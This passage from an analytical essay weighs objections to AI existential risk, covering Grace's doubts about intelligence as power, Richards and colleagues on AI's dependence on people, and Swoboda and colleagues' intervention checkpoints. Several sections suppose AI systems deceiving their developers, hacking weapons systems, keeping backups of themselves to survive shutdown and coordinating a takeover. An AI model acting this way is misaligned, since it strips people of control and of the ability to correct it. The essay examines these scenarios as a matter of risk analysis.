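Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this picture shows a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He notes that all its feedback loops make matters worse. But people respond to what they expect, as when customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. People who expect to lose their influence may organise against the loss, and the conflict could slow, redirect or reverse the process.

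This is a serious objection to any claim that the drift is inevitable. Kulveit and colleagues answer that resistance depends on people being needed. A strike is no threat to an employer with machine workers, and soldiers can't refuse orders that a government gives to drones. That suggests people would have to act early. Jedlička thinks they might, though he warns that the social upheaval could itself be very disruptive.

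### Whether intelligence is such a large advantage

Grace doubts that an AI somewhat smarter than people could overpower them. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean. She argues that human-level intelligence gives a person very little power by itself, and that Bob's power comes from what other people have discovered and from the vast number of people who cooperate to supply him.

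Extra intelligence doesn't seem to bring much control within a society either. Grace cites estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. AI systems would also start at a disadvantage, because they don't own property or receive wages, and employers have reason to avoid workers whose values they can't check. People can use AI tools themselves, which reduces AI systems' advantage over them. Some tasks also leave little room for improvement. For example, a fork designed by a superhuman AI would still be much like an ordinary fork.

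Grace's argument is persuasive about a single AI, but Karnofsky's copies would be more like a society than like Alice. They could share discoveries and divide up work, and Grace herself guesses that AI would be better than people at coordinating and at absorbing humanity's stored knowledge. The income figures compare people who each have one body and the same hours in a day, and someone with an IQ of 130 who could make a million copies of themselves would probably earn more than someone with the same IQ who couldn't.

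Distrust may not hold AI back for long either, because the savings are so large. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 could do an hour's worth of debugging for $1 to $10, while a software engineer would cost $50 to $100. A company that refused to use AI it didn't fully trust could lose business to one that accepted the risk.

Grace also argues that the case for AI risk seems to prove too much, because it would apply to corporations as well. They too pursue goals, seek power and can do things no individual can, yet people mostly keep them under control. One difference is that corporations consist of people, who can resign, strike or report wrongdoing. Grace accepts that such differences may exist but says the risk argument then has to include them. Kulveit and colleagues include this one by explaining how automation would remove these checks.

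Grace still calls existential risk from AI a reasonable concern, though she sees no reason to think it overwhelmingly likely. Her doubts count most against a fast takeover. If several decades passed before AI did most of the world's thinking, people would have a long time to learn how to deal with its attempts to gain power.

### Whether AI would need people

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 Noema essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, rejects the idea that a more intelligent species naturally wipes out a less intelligent one. In the Late Devonian period, plants spread and changed the atmosphere. Scientists think this helped cause the loss of three-quarters of all species, many of which were probably more intelligent than plants.

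Richards and colleagues write that one species drives another extinct by competing for its resources, hunting or over-consuming it, or altering its environment. They argue that AI does none of these, because it can't physically hunt people, and people control its effect on the climate and supply all its electricity and chips. In their view, a superintelligence would presumably understand this dependence and try to preserve humanity, much as people have reason to preserve the plants that produce their oxygen.

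This is a good argument against an AI killing everyone soon, since the power stations it needs would stop working. But people would be protected only as long as the AI depended on them. Richards and colleagues accept that a superintelligence might decide to kill people if machines ran everything from mining to chip-making. They expect that to take a long time, because robotics is advancing much more slowly than software.

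But an AI that needs people alive doesn't have to leave them in charge, just as farmers depend on their cattle but still control them. If AI systems permanently took control and kept people working in mines and power stations, that would be an existential catastrophe even though humanity had survived.

The plants involved in the Devonian extinction did enormous damage without intelligence or hostile intent. That weakens the claim that the cleverest species always wins, but it supports the worry that people could lose out to a process that no human or machine intended.

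### Chances to intervene

Richards and colleagues also think that people would have many opportunities to stop a dangerous AI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a formal argument. Before a superintelligence could threaten humanity, people would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction and fail to switch it off. People could intervene at each checkpoint, so they can prevent the catastrophe.

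Swoboda and colleagues think most of the checkpoints would come too late. A superintelligence could make money on financial markets, hack into weapons systems and store backups of itself around the world. It could also become so entangled with power grids and banks that shutting it down would cause chaos. They see more hope in not building it, but that would require people to recognise the danger and cooperate. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading AI company joined it.

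Their reply about the later checkpoints moves too quickly from Bostrom's definition of superintelligence to the conclusion that such a system would anticipate attempts to shut it down and prepare for them. The complaint about godlike AI is fairest here, because a system that plans much better than humans can still lose, particularly if it starts without weapons or property.

The later checkpoints would be more useful against human-level systems like those Karnofsky describes. People could cut the power to a data centre, and the copies there might have no backup. But people would be much more willing to build and deploy such systems, because each one would look no more dangerous than a capable employee, so they might pass the early checkpoints without treating them as decisions about humanity's future.

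People may also fail to use their chances to intervene. If they had an independent 50 percent chance of stopping the threat at each of five checkpoints, they would miss all five only about 3 percent of the time. If there were also a 30 percent chance that competition between companies and countries would prevent action at every checkpoint, the chance of missing all five would rise to about 32 percent. Adding more checkpoints would barely lower that figure, because the same competition could prevent action at those too.

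### How the two objections interact

If AI is not godlike, people have a better chance of noticing and correcting mistakes in its goals. A system with ordinary abilities will sometimes deceive clumsily or try to seize resources and fail. Its developers can then retrain it, and they will know better what to look for in the next one. Karnofsky also expects warning signs, but he points out that rebels often avoid hopeless fights and then rise up quickly when they see a chance of winning. Early failures help most if people act on them before there are many such systems.

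Assuming that AI is less powerful also weakens the objection that any system able to take over would have to understand people very well. If many systems took over together, most could be hacking, trading or designing equipment while a few dealt with humans. The hackers could take part without understanding people especially well.

Even these systems would probably know that people don't want to die or lose control of their future. But sceptics would still need a reason to expect the systems to act on this knowledge.

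Neither objection gives much reason to dismiss the gradual route. An AI that manages a company may understand perfectly that its owners want lower costs and more influence over regulators, and act accordingly. The harm comes from many such systems serving people whose aims conflict. Better understanding would prevent this harm only if the AI put humanity's interests above its owners' instructions, and few companies would buy such an AI.

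The table shows which combinations of views are consistent and what the consistent ones need.

| View | Consistent? | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be too weak to take over, whatever its goals | Yes | Limits that apply to millions of copies as well as to one |
| AI may become immensely powerful but will do what people want | Yes | A reason why its knowledge would govern its behaviour |
| AI will be weak but will understand people well | Yes | Evidence of understanding that doesn't rely on its being powerful |
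| AI will be weak, and its great power guarantees that it will understand people | No | |
| AI won't be godlike and will understand people, but could still take over | Yes | Bad motives, large numbers and coordination |
| Each AI will do what its owner wants, but humanity could still lose control | Yes | Competition that people fail to restrain |

Defenders of the risk argument can contradict themselves too. They may describe a machine that could defeat any attempt to switch it off, then answer doubts about it by saying that human-level AI would be enough for a takeover. Both scenarios may deserve concern, but each needs its own probability estimate, and human-level systems would not have a superintelligence's ability to survive a shutdown.

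A careful sceptic can use both objections by applying them to different systems, arguing that people would correct the weaker ones and that the most powerful would understand what people want and, with suitable training, do it. The difficulty is with systems in between, which might be numerous enough to resist correction before their developers had made them reliably do what people want. Karnofsky's 300 million copies could be in that position even if none of them were smarter than a person.
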